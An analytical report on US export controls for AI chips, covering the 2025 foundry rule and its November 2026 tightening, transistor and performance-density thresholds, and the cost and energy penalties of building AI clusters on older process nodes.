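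The rules in force at the time left much of the checking to the foundry. Since October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer claimed. BIS later acknowledged two weaknesses in that warning. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can meet the performance threshold in entry 3A090, and a customer could order a die just under that number, then hire a packaging firm to build it into something more powerful. In November 2024, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain AI-capable chips at 7 nm or finer. In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued a rule for all foundries.

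### The foundry rule of January 2025

The rule requires a foundry or packaging firm that wants to export an advanced-node logic chip to presume that the chip belongs under 3A090.a, the top category of AI chips, and that the designer intended it for data centers.

Entry 3A090 excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are not designed or marketed for data centers, which normally exempts phone processors from AI-chip controls. Under the presumption, however, a foundry has to treat a phone processor as a data-center chip until it can show otherwise.

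BIS based the limit on the process node because a foundry always knows which process it is running. The foundry may know little about the chip's performance, because its contract may forbid it to analyze the customer's design file, and even with the file, engineers find it hard to work out how fast the finished chip will be. The transistor count depends partly on what else goes into the package, but the foundry can ask the packaging firm.

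A company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- An "approved" or "authorized" designer supplies a data sheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, and the figures are outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package is below the transistor limit.
- A packaging firm on an approved list does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

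In January 2025, BIS named 33 approved designers, including Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Tesla and the payments company Block, and 24 approved packaging firms. It vets each company's ownership, export record and ability to prevent diversion. A company cannot apply if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, because BIS reasons that it could come under heavy pressure to give the foundry false information.

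Authorized status was a temporary arrangement for the many designers not yet on the list. It was open to companies headquartered in Taiwan or in countries from two groups of US partners, known as A:1 and A:5, provided they had no parent in an embargoed country and let the foundry report on them. Every quarter the foundry tells BIS what it sold to each authorized designer and how much. It also fills in a vetting form meant to identify front companies, stating whether the designer lacks a website, whether its order is too large for a firm of its size, whether it is paying above the market price, and whether its technical leaders also work for a company on a US screening list.

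The limit is 30 billion transistors for each finished package. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The limit for packages with HBM stays at 30 billion, so one with 29 billion transistors still passes. The drafting is careless in places. The text gives no figure for 2028. In one paragraph, BIS wrote that foundries should presume that packages "below 30 billion transistors" are controlled, but the explanation at the front of the rule makes clear that it meant packages above 30 billion.

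A foundry estimates the number of transistors on a die by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. Real designs are less dense than this, so the estimate is usually too high. If the estimate is still below the limit, the foundry can be confident that the die passes. In a close case, the foundry or packaging firm can estimate the number from the layout file instead.

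The total covers every advanced-node logic die in the package. A package with two 7 nm dies of 20 billion transistors each counts as 40 billion, so dividing a processor into two dies does not lower its total. Memory dies and logic dies from older planar processes add nothing to the total.

### Thirty billion transistors in square millimeters

WikiChip, a reference site on processors, has published transistor density estimates for TSMC's main processes. Dividing 30 billion transistors by a process's density gives the largest die area that passes under the simple calculation. One lithography exposure can print at most 858 square millimeters.

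| TSMC process | Million transistors per mm² | Area for 30 billion | Share of largest die | Area for 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 28.9 | 1,038 mm² | 121% | 1,384 mm² |
| 7 nm | 91.2 | 329 mm² | 38% | 439 mm² |
| 5 nm | 138.2 | 217 mm² | 25% | 289 mm² |

A 16 nm die that fills the whole exposure field holds only about 24.8 billion transistors, so the limit can affect a 16 nm product only if the package holds more than one die. Nvidia's V100 of 2017, which had 21.1 billion transistors on an 815-square-millimeter die made with the closely related 12 nm process, would have been well under the limit.

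At 7 nm, the limit of 30 billion transistors affects any die larger than about 329 square millimeters. A die of 450 square millimeters would have about 41 billion transistors, which is over the new limit but below the 50 billion in the old warning. At 5 nm, a die reaches the limit at about 217 square millimeters, a quarter of the exposure field. An earlier WikiChip estimate for 5 nm, 171.3 million transistors per square millimeter, would lower that area to 175 square millimeters. The choice of density figure can therefore decide whether a mid-sized die passes, at least until someone examines the layout file.

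The same uncertainty affects the label 16/14 nm. In 2017, Intel reported a density of 37.5 million transistors per square millimeter for its 14 nm process. At that density, a chip with 30 billion transistors would take up 800 square millimeters, which just fits within a single lithography exposure.

The simple method overstates the H100's transistor count. Multiplying the chip's area of 814 square millimeters by 138.2 million gives 112 billion transistors, but the H100, which is made on a 5 nm-class process, has 80 billion. This error is on the side of caution. A more serious weakness is that transistor count is only an approximate guide to AI performance. If a designer scaled the H100 down to 30 billion transistors and its TPP fell in proportion, the TPP would still be about 5,900, well above the 4,800 at which 3A090.a applies. The scaling would not be exact, because connections to memory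 and to other chips do not shrink in proportion, but a chip designed purely for AI could plausibly be under the transistor limit and over the performance threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security considers it "very unlikely" that a package below the transistor limit is an advanced AI chip. This is reasonable for most orders, since most designs use their transistors for many things besides multiplying matrices. It is less reasonable for a customer who knows the rule and could design a chip to stay under the limit. Staying under the limit only removes the presumption that the package is an advanced AI chip, and a chip that exceeds the performance threshold still needs a license. But by then the foundry has an attestation that gives it little reason to suspect a problem.

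### The changes of November 2026

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is known mainly for limiting the computing power that foreign data centers rent to Chinese companies, and BIS (2026) announced it in those terms. It also tightened the foundry rule in two ways.

It first restricted the use of transistor counts. Foundries and packaging firms can no longer rely on the two attestation routes if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a listed country (National Law Review, 2026). The listed countries are the three groups that US rules single out over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, plus five countries, including Singapore, to which the same rule extended chip licensing. A designer in one of these countries generally has to be approved or authorized. Foundries must check location and parent separately, so the restriction covers a subsidiary in Germany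 with a Chinese parent as well as a Singapore office with an American parent.

The second change concerns chips that do belong under 3A090.a. If their designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry or packaging firm now needs a license to send them anywhere, including to a US ally. Holland & Knight notes that Israel has many chip designers but is outside the country groups whose companies can be authorized, so an Israeli company that designs advanced AI chips and does not yet have approval faces immediate disruption.

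| Designer | January 2025 | From November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorized | Designer's data sheet can overcome the presumption | No change |
| Neither, in a listed country or with a parent there | Transistor count can overcome it | Count generally no longer accepted |
| Neither, elsewhere | Transistor count can overcome it | Count still accepted |

The change appears to block Chinese designers almost completely. They cannot become approved or authorized, and the transistor count was their only way to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the change more mildly, as a narrowing of the options, but it also ties the affected routes to where the designer or its parent is based.

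The change was meant to stop orders through front companies. Under the 2025 rule, a Chinese buyer could set up a design firm in Singapore, order dies below the limit and have an approved packaging firm vouch for them. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026), a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, describes this as the route Washington wanted to close. It says the change also hurts Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms, which had used that route to process orders from third countries quickly.

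The new restrictions make approval far more valuable just as the temporary alternative is running out. Authorized status was due to become harder to get after April 13, 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31 because companies needed more time to apply and the agency needed more time to process applications. After that date, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. A designer that applies on December 31 would lose the status at the end of June 2027 if BIS had not decided by then. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more applications and 20 more approved designers.

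### Phones and cars

If export licensing were based on process node alone, BIS would have to review most of the world's smartphones. Manufacturers sell more than a billion smartphones a year, and most have a FinFET processor, which puts them within the US threshold for controls. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about three quarters of its wafer revenue from processes at 7 nm and below, and smartphones brought in about 30 percent of its total revenue.

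The limit of 30 billion transistors separated phone chips from AI chips fairly well. Apple's A17 Pro, a phone processor from 2023, and the XRING O1, which the Chinese company Xiaomi introduced in 2025, are both made at 3 nm and have 19 billion transistors each. The limit works less well for large personal computers, such as those with Apple's 134-billion-transistor M2 Ultra, but Apple is an approved designer and needs only its data sheet.

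Car chips fall on both sides of the limit. Nvidia's Thor, a computer for automated driving, has 77 billion transistors, and the Chinese carmaker NIO says that its 5 nm driving chip has more than 50 billion. Covering these chips is not clearly a mistake, since they run large neural networks and a buyer could put them to other uses. Among the microcontrollers that run engines and brakes, Infineon's current AURIX family is made at 28 nm, and STMicroelectronics uses 28 nm FD-SOI for its Stellar family. US law does not restrict either family. Both would be "advanced computer chips" under the draft agreement, but the label would have no consequences for them because nobody would class a brake controller as an AI chip.

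This is the main strength of the two-step design in the draft agreement. Its node threshold can be generous because the second step separates AI chips from other chips. But everything then depends on the definition of an AI chip, which the parties would have to apply to products that do not exist yet.

The November revision removed the American rule's second step for the designers the US government trusts least. If the revision works as National Law Review describes, a foundry that makes the XRING O1 can no longer use the chip's count of 19 billion transistors to show that it is a phone chip, and would need a license to deliver it. The node largely determines whether Xiaomi's chips need a license, but it has almost no practical effect on Apple's. The rule still specifies a kind of transistor, but who designed the chip now matters more than how the foundry made it.

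There is a reasonable case for accepting this. The Sophgo dies harmed the United States more than any number of delayed phones would, and a foundry can check a company's address more easily than the purpose of its design. But refusing a phone order does nothing to limit AI computing power, and it gives SMIC a customer whose money helps improve the process that Huawei uses for AI chips. A Chinese designer who wants to stay with a foreign foundry can also order a planar chip at 22 or 28 nm, which the presumption does not cover, and accept the loss of performance.

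## What is lost by making AI chips on older processes

A limit on process node restrains AI only to the extent that older nodes are worse for AI. A designer who uses an older process needs more chips, electricity and money for the same work. The disadvantage is greater for training, the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers, than for inference, running the finished model for users.

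### What a smaller transistor improves

A finer process puts more transistors on each square millimeter. Lithography limits the size of a die, so density determines how much arithmetic circuitry the die can hold. Nvidia's H100 is almost the same size as its 12 nm V100 but has nearly four times as many transistors.

Each transistor also uses less energy. Switching it means charging or draining a small electrical capacitance, and the power a chip draws is roughly

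power = transistors switching × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Smaller transistors have less capacitance and work at a somewhat lower voltage. They also switch faster, which allows a higher clock speed if the chip can get rid of the heat. Until about 2005, manufacturers lowered the voltage with each generation, so chips gained transistors and speed without running hotter. Leakage then ruled out further large cuts in voltage, and density has since risen faster than energy per operation has fallen.

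*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives recent estimates, with 12 nm set to 1:

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Switching delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

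If the power estimates apply at equal clock speed, a 12 nm chip remade at 3 nm with the same area and clock would have seven times as many transistors and draw three times the power. If the cooling could not handle the extra power, the new chip could do about 2.3 times as much arithmetic at the original power.

### Why memory and wiring gain less

On-chip memory, or SRAM, has shrunk less than logic on newer processes. It stores each bit in a cell of six transistors whose two halves must match closely, and random differences between transistors matter more as the transistors shrink. The cells were also already packed about as tightly as possible, so they gain little from the layout techniques that make logic denser. TSMC's published cell size fell by a factor of 3.5 between 16 and 5 nm, while WikiChip's density estimates for the same processes rose by a factor of 4.8. TSMC's main 3 nm process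 kept the 5 nm cell.

The American company Cerebras makes wafer-sized processors that all have the same area, so they show the effect clearly. Between the 7 nm and 5 nm versions, the number of transistors rose from 2.6 trillion to 4 trillion, but memory grew only from 40 to 44 gigabytes.

The circuits that send signals off the chip shrink even less. They have to drive long wires at voltages that suit the memory or the neighboring chip, and the metal contacts under the die have their own minimum spacing.

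Moving data also uses energy that a finer process barely reduces, because a millimeter of wire has about the same capacitance at any node. Nvidia researchers estimated in 2017 that reading one bit from HBM takes about 4 picojoules, or 64 picojoules for a 16-bit number. At its rated speed and power, the H100 spends about 0.7 picojoules on a 16-bit operation. A chip therefore has to use each fetched number dozens of times before the arithmetic takes more energy than the fetch.

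### Estimates of cost and energy

The best-known estimates come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Its brief *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) defined state-of-the-art chips as those made at 16 nm or finer and concluded that they were at least ten times as cost-effective over three years as similar chips made with old technology. *AI Chips*, the longer report behind the brief, attributed much of the difference to electricity costs.

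The underlying model takes a hypothetical 5 nm processor and asks what the same computing capacity would cost at older nodes. According to eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs*, the processor has 90.7 billion transistors on 610 square millimeters, and a wafer yields 71.4 of them. The last column adds the silicon to three years of electricity:

| Node | Wafer price | Silicon for one processor | Electricity per year | Three-year total |
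|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $2,891 | $453 | $2,320 | $7,413 |
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 | $622 | $2,197 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 | $242 | $959 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 | $194 | $820 |

The 28 nm version costs nine times as much as the 5 nm one, and the 16 nm version costs 2.7 times as much. The well-known tenfold penalty therefore begins at about 28 nm and is a poor guide to the penalty for a 14 or 16 nm chip.

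Parts of the model are doubtful. A critique on the trade site SemiWiki compared the model's capital costs per wafer with an independent estimate and found that they agreed at 90 nm but diverged at finer nodes. The model's energy saving between 28 and 16 nm, a factor of 3.7, also looks too large. Nvidia rated its 28 nm M40 at 7 trillion operations per second and its 16 nm P40 at 12 trillion, both at 250 watts, so operations per watt improved by a factor of only 1.7.

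*Defying Moore* estimates a larger saving in silicon costs from moving to 5 nm than CSET did. Its 5 nm wafer costs 2.1 times as much as its 12 nm wafer, compared with 4.3 times in CSET's model. Its cost per transistor therefore falls by almost half between 12 and 5 nm, while CSET's silicon cost for the same computing capacity falls by only 28 percent. Between 5 and 3 nm, the cost per transistor in *Defying Moore* falls by just 4 percent. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* cites Taiwanese press reports of $18,000 to $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, about $30,000 at 2 nm and perhaps $45,000 at 1.6 nm.

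Designing a chip is also cheaper at older nodes. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* cites estimates of $51 million at 28 nm and $106 million at 16/14 nm. It suggests about $280 million at 5 nm, if the early estimates for that node prove as inflated as those for earlier nodes were.

### How much comes from process and how much from design

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 of NVIDIA's data center graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2007 and 2025. Rated 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 years. They credit the performance gains to hardware support for 16-bit numbers, circuits specialized for multiplying matrices, and larger or multi-die processors. They don't separately measure how much the manufacturing process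 contributed, and note that a closer analysis would need design details that chip companies don't disclose.

Comparing two of the chips roughly separates the gains from design and the gains from process. Nvidia made the P100 at 16 nm and the V100 at 12 nm, a refinement of the same process, and rated both at 300 watts. The V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the P100 about 21 trillion. The V100's die is a third larger, but most of the sixfold gain came from its new matrix circuits. From the V100 to the H100, operations per watt rose by a factor of 3.4. If the process contributed a factor of 2.3, as *Defying Moore* implies, everything else contributed a factor of about 1.5.

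*Defying Moore* itself makes a stronger claim, that moving from 12 to 3 nm speeds up language models by at most 2.9 times. Its model divides running time into a share *m* spent waiting for memory, a share *c* spent on arithmetic and a share *l* lost to other delays:

speedup = 1 ÷ (*m* + *c*/14.5 + *l*/2.6)

The 14.5 is the product of a 6.7-fold gain in density and a 2.2-fold gain in speed. Because the model holds memory bandwidth constant, *m* does not shrink. With shares of 0.26, 0.64 and 0.10, the result is 2.9.

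That result depends heavily on how time is split between arithmetic and memory. If arithmetic took 90 percent of the time and memory 10 percent, as might happen in well-organized training, the same formula would give 6.2. The figure of 14.5 also overstates the finer process's advantage, because a chip that used its full gains in both density and speed would overheat.

*Defying Moore* also simulates a specialized 12 nm design called Galileo. One version, with 498 square millimeters of silicon and a power limit of 200 watts, was 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's 7 nm A100 at inference and 2.2 times as fast at training. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the 350-watt model of the H100 at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training, though it was slower than the H100 at training BERT, the language model in the test suite.

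Nobody has built Galileo, and BERT is tiny by present standards. By its simulated rating, the smaller version would perform almost four times as many operations per watt as the V100, a real chip made on a 12 nm process. Even if the simulation is right, this comparison is between a specialized design and a general-purpose GPU. A company with access to a 5 nm process could use it to build Galileo and benefit from both the specialized design and the newer process. The simulation is therefore better evidence that chips made on older processes can reach a given level of performance than that they can keep up with chips made on newer ones. The first point matters more for an international agreement that tries to prevent dangerous training runs, and the second for export controls that try to preserve a lead.

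### Three chips on older processes

The American company Groq designed its first language processing unit (LPU) for fast inference, and GlobalFoundries made it at 14 nm. The die measures 25 by 29 millimeters. Groq rated the chip at 188 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 750 trillion with 8-bit integers. It has 230 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM, so a large model has to be spread over hundreds of chips. Bitar, Vayalapra and colleagues report in *SHIP* that Groq used 576 chips, in 72 servers of eight, to run OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B.

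The design suits text generation because a language model produces one token (a word fragment) at a time and must reread its stored numbers for each one, and SRAM delivers those numbers much faster than HBM. Bitar and colleagues, who have since moved to Nvidia, compared the LPU with Nvidia's newer B200 on a larger model. On samples of real traffic, the Groq system produced more text in total and delivered it faster to each user, but it used 1,520 chips, while the Nvidia system used eight. Including the rest of the system, each LPU has 388 watts of provisioned power and each B200 has 1,788, so the Groq system needs about 590 kilowatts and the Nvidia system about 14. Bitar and colleagues acknowledge that Groq's peak computing efficiency doesn't match Nvidia's.

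Cerebras's first wafer-scale engine, made at TSMC on a 16 nm process, has 46,225 square millimeters of silicon, 18 gigabytes of SRAM and a system power of about 20 kilowatts. In *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (2020), Kamil Rocki and colleagues used it to solve the equations of a fluid-flow problem at 860 trillion operations per second, about a third of its peak. That was roughly 200 times as fast as 16,384 processor cores of a conventional supercomputer, because the data never had to leave the wafer. Cerebras didn't publish a conventional peak rating, but these figures imply a peak of about 2.5 quadrillion operations per second. Per watt, that is only a sixth of what an H100 server achieves.

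IBM's NorthPole is a 12 nm inference chip of about 800 square millimeters, with 224 megabytes of memory placed beside its computing cores. IBM rates it at more than 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second. *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (2023) reports that it classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made on a comparable 12 nm process. A year later, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards drawing a total of 672 watts. The system produced 28,356 tokens per second and was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as the GPU with the lowest delay. That comparison favors NorthPole, because GPUs are more efficient when they serve many users at once with longer delays.

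| Chip | Process | Silicon area | Rated or implied peak | Power | Strongest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq LPU | 14 nm | 725 mm² | 188 trillion (16-bit) | 388 W with share of system | Fast text generation |
| Cerebras, first version | 16 nm | 46,225 mm² | About 2,500 trillion (mostly 16-bit) | 20 kW system | Fluid simulation |
| IBM NorthPole | 12 nm | About 800 mm² | Over 200 trillion (8-bit) | 42 W per card in the language test | Image and small language models |

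Each design got its advantage by keeping data close to the arithmetic, so a finer process wasn't the only way to save energy. But Groq and Cerebras moved to finer processes as soon as they could. Groq's next LPU uses Samsung's 4 nm process, and Cerebras went to 7 and then 5 nm. All three designs use FinFETs, so they fall within both the US definition and the draft agreement's 28 nm limit.

Google's first tensor processing unit, which Norman Jouppi and colleagues described in 2017, was an AI chip made on a 28 nm process. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second within a power limit of 75 watts. The H100's rated 8-bit performance per watt is only 2.3 times as high, but Google's chip only did inference, and its external memory was about a hundred times slower than the H100's.

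### Matching 10,000 H100s

The size of the penalty becomes clearer for a whole training cluster. Ten thousand H100s have a combined rating of about 10 quintillion 16-bit operations per second (10¹⁹). A calculation of what it would take to match them on older processes needs several assumptions:

- The older chips copy the H100's design and number format, and both clusters achieve the same fraction of their rated speed.
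- The 14 nm chip has the V100's 21.1 billion transistors and its clock of 1.5 gigahertz, compared with 1.8 for the H100. It then takes 4.5 of them to replace one H100.
- The 28 nm chip has the transistor density of Nvidia's M40 and its clock of 1.1 gigahertz, on a die the size of the H100's. It takes about 12 to replace one H100.
- An operation at 14 nm takes three times the H100's energy, following the 16 nm estimate in *Defying Moore*. At 28 nm it takes between 5 times, if the step from 28 to 16 nm saved what the M40 and P40 suggest, and 12 times, as in CSET's model.
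- Servers and networks add to the chips' power in the same proportion as in an H100 server, which draws 10.2 kilowatts for eight chips.
- Each older chip costs its maker $5,000 to produce and install, including memory, packaging and a share of the server and network. Design costs extra. An installed H100 costs $40,000 at market prices.
- Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for three years, without cooling.

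| | H100 | 14 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 45,000 | 121,000 |
| Power | 13 MW | 38 MW | 66–153 MW |
| Hardware and design | $400 million | $331 million | $656 million |
| Electricity | $27 million | $80 million | $139–321 million |
| Total | $427 million | $411 million | $795–977 million |

The 14 nm cluster costs about as much as the H100 cluster only because the table compares a buyer's own production costs with Nvidia's selling price. If H100s also cost $5,000 each and design costs were left out for all three clusters, the 14 nm cluster would cost four times as much as the H100 cluster, and the 28 nm cluster 10 to 12 times as much. But a government shut out of the market would face its own production costs and couldn't buy H100s at Nvidia's price. If each older chip cost $10,000, the government's totals would rise to about $640 million for 14 nm and $1.4 to $1.6 billion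 for 28 nm.

Memory, packaging, networking and power supply would be harder to obtain than the silicon dies. A wafer holds about 63 dies of this size. If 60 percent of them worked, the 28 nm cluster would need about 3,200 wafers, a small part of one month's output at a large factory. At CSET's wafer prices, each working die would cost under $110, even at 14 nm.

The weakest assumption is that all the clusters would achieve the same fraction of their rated speed. Chips constantly exchange partial results during training, and a cluster with 12 times as many chips has much more communication to organize. If the clusters of older chips achieved only half the H100s' fraction, they would need twice as many chips as estimated. The 14 nm cluster would then need 90,000 chips and 76 megawatts, and cost about $720 million in total. The 28 nm cluster would need 242,000 chips and up to 306 megawatts,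 and cost between $1.5 billion and $1.9 billion.

These disadvantages are serious for a company competing on price, but they would not stop a determined state. A 28 nm cluster equivalent to 1,000 H100s would need about 12,000 chips and 7 to 15 megawatts. Running at 40 percent of its rated speed, it would reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. This supports setting the threshold at 28 nm, as the draft agreement does, rather than at 16/14 nm, as the United States does.

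Groq's actual chip can be used to check the 14 nm estimate. Matching the cluster's rated 16-bit speed would take about 53,000 LPUs, close to the calculated 45,000, and they would draw only about 20 megawatts. But their combined memory would be 12 terabytes, compared with 800 for the H100s. Training a trillion-parameter model by the usual method takes about 16 terabytes for the parameters and the data used to update them, which is more than the LPUs would have even before storing any intermediate results. A rating in operations per second can therefore make a chip look suitable for training when it isn't.

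### Why the penalty is smaller for inference

Inference has two stages. When the model processes a user's prompt, it handles many tokens at once, and how fast the chip does arithmetic limits the speed, much as in training. When the model generates the answer, the chip spends most of its time reading from memory.

A model with 30 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 60 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read the whole model 56 times a second and generate at most 56 tokens a second for a single user. Each token takes about 60 billion operations, so generating tokens at that rate uses a third of one percent of the H100's rated speed. The 14 nm chip from the cluster calculation would generate tokens just as fast if it had the same memory.

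Serving many users together changes this, because the chip can use each number it reads for all of them. If we ignore the memory that holds each conversation, arithmetic limits the H100 starting at about 295 simultaneous users, and the 14 nm chip starting at about 65. Above about 65 users, the older chip falls behind, and at 295 it produces less than a quarter as much text as the H100. The penalty therefore depends on how many users the operator can group together and how long they will wait.

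It also depends on getting the memory. *Defying Moore* points out that HBM2, an earlier generation, works with 16 nm chips, and AMD sold a 28 nm graphics processor with the first generation of HBM in 2015. But the V100's HBM2 delivered only 0.9 terabytes per second, which would reduce the single user's 56 tokens to 15. For text generation, access to recent HBM can matter more than the processor's node. A limit on HBM would not affect designs such as Groq's, which avoid HBM by using hundreds of chips.

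## Limits on the performance of the finished chip

How a chip was made is only indirect evidence of what it can do, so US export rules also cover the finished chip's performance, using two measures of how fast it does arithmetic. Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, which largely determines how fast a chip generates text, so BIS has had to add separate limits on memory.

### Total processing performance

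The formula for total processing performance is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and multiplying matrices consists almost entirely of such steps. The formula doubles MacTOPS because data sheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the data sheet's figure, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. A chip reaches the threshold of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

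Under the technical notes to entry 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reprinted in February 2025, the rate is the theoretical maximum, so time a chip spends waiting for data does not lower it. BIS assumes that this maximum is the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. The notes also define the bit length as that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, so a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers by 4-bit numbers counts as 16-bit. If a chip supports several number formats, the one with the highest TPP counts.

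Nvidia's recent chips can skip part of the work if two of every four stored numbers are zero, and their data sheets often advertise the doubled rate that results. Under another note, TPP uses the ordinary rate, without skipping, for chips that can process matrices with or without this pattern of zeros. An exporter who used the larger number from an H100 data sheet would get twice the correct TPP.

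### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone invites buyers to use more and smaller chips. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each have as much rated arithmetic as one with 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the chip rule of October 2023, gives this workaround as the reason for a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

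The applicable die area, in square millimeters, includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors. According to CSET's analysis of the rule, a Commerce Department official clarified that the entire area of such a die counts, including its on-chip memory, but separate stacks of HBM do not.

CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 but could not without also restricting discontinued data-center chips and consumer gaming chips. Density separates old chips from new ones. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 on 815 square millimeters, a density of 2.5 TPP per square millimeter, and is not covered by the entry. A new chip with the same TPP on a quarter of the area would have a density of 9.8 and need a license.

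For chips designed or marketed for data centers, the two measures combine like this:

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered | Lower tier | Top tier |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Not covered | Lower tier | Lower tier | Top tier |
| 4,800 or more | Top tier | Top tier | Top tier | Top tier |

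Exporting a top-tier data-center chip to China requires an ordinary license. For a lower-tier chip, the exporter can instead notify BIS before the first shipment, and the government has 25 days to object. Exporters can't use this option for military buyers.

A chip that is not designed or marketed for data centers is covered only if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and it then qualifies for the notification procedure. According to CSET, officials and lawyers judge a chip's purpose by its features, such as a socket for high-speed connections to other chips, and by the company's advertising.

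### A chip with no countable area

Excluding planar silicon from the area prevents designers from lowering a chip's density by adding a large, cheap die made on an old process. But a chip made entirely at 28 nm has an applicable die area of zero, so its density is undefined, and the entry gives no value for this case.

An exporter could argue that a planar chip has no performance density, so the only limit is a TPP of 4,800. A strict official could reply that density rises without bound as the area shrinks toward zero, so any planar data-center chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more belongs in the top tier. The exporter's reading fits the rule's purpose much better, because the density measure is meant to identify advanced chips, and it would be odd to treat a 28 nm chip more strictly than the same design at 16 nm. An exporter who needs certainty can ask BIS to classify the product.

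The gap has had little practical importance because planar chips are slow. The 28 nm copy of the H100 in the cluster calculation above would have a TPP of about 1,300, below every limit. A package with two or three of these dies would have a TPP between 2,600 and 3,900, and whether it was restricted would depend on how the rules treat planar silicon. A package with four would exceed 4,800, the limit that applies regardless of transistor type.

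### The H100, the H20 and a gaming card

The rates in this table come from Nvidia's published specifications, without the doubling for zeros:

| | H100 | H20 | GeForce RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second | 989 (16-bit) | 148 (16-bit) | 660.6 (8-bit) |
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 | 5,285 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² | 609 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 1,008 GB/s |
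| Result under the 2023 thresholds | Top tier | Not covered | Top tier, notification enough |

The H20 is just below two limits. A 1.4 percent increase in its TPP, to 2,400, would put it in the lower tier. Its density is 2.9, and a density of 3.2 would also put it in that tier. Nvidia stayed below both limits by using a die the size of the H100's and disabling much of its arithmetic capacity. The disabled circuits still count as area, which lowers the density. On a die half the size, the same active circuits would have a density of 5.8 and fall in the lower tier, so the rule gave Nvidia a reason to use more silicon than the chip needed.

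The RTX 4090 has a density of 8.7, far above the 5.92 threshold, but that threshold applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centers. The card is sold for games, so it is covered only because its TPP exceeds 4,800. Nvidia soon released the RTX 4090 D for China with a TPP of about 4,708, which removed it from the entry. Its successor, the RTX 5090 D, has a TPP of about 4,750. A manufacturer's stated purpose may not restrict buyers much. Press reports in late 2023 described Chinese workshops that took RTX 4090 cards apart and rebuilt them with slimmer coolers so that several would fit in a server.

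### Link speed, 2022 to 2023

The October 2022 definition covered chips that both reached 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes the second condition as a total over all inputs and outputs, in both directions, excluding connections to volatile memory. The rule applied only to China, and license applications faced a presumption of denial.

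The link condition had a technical basis, since slow links leave chips waiting for each other's results during training. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could escape it by reducing whichever capability was easier to do without. Nvidia reduced the link speed in the A800 and left its arithmetic speed unchanged. The H800 also kept the H100's 16-bit and 8-bit rates, so for about a year Nvidia could legally sell China a chip whose TPP was more than three times the threshold.

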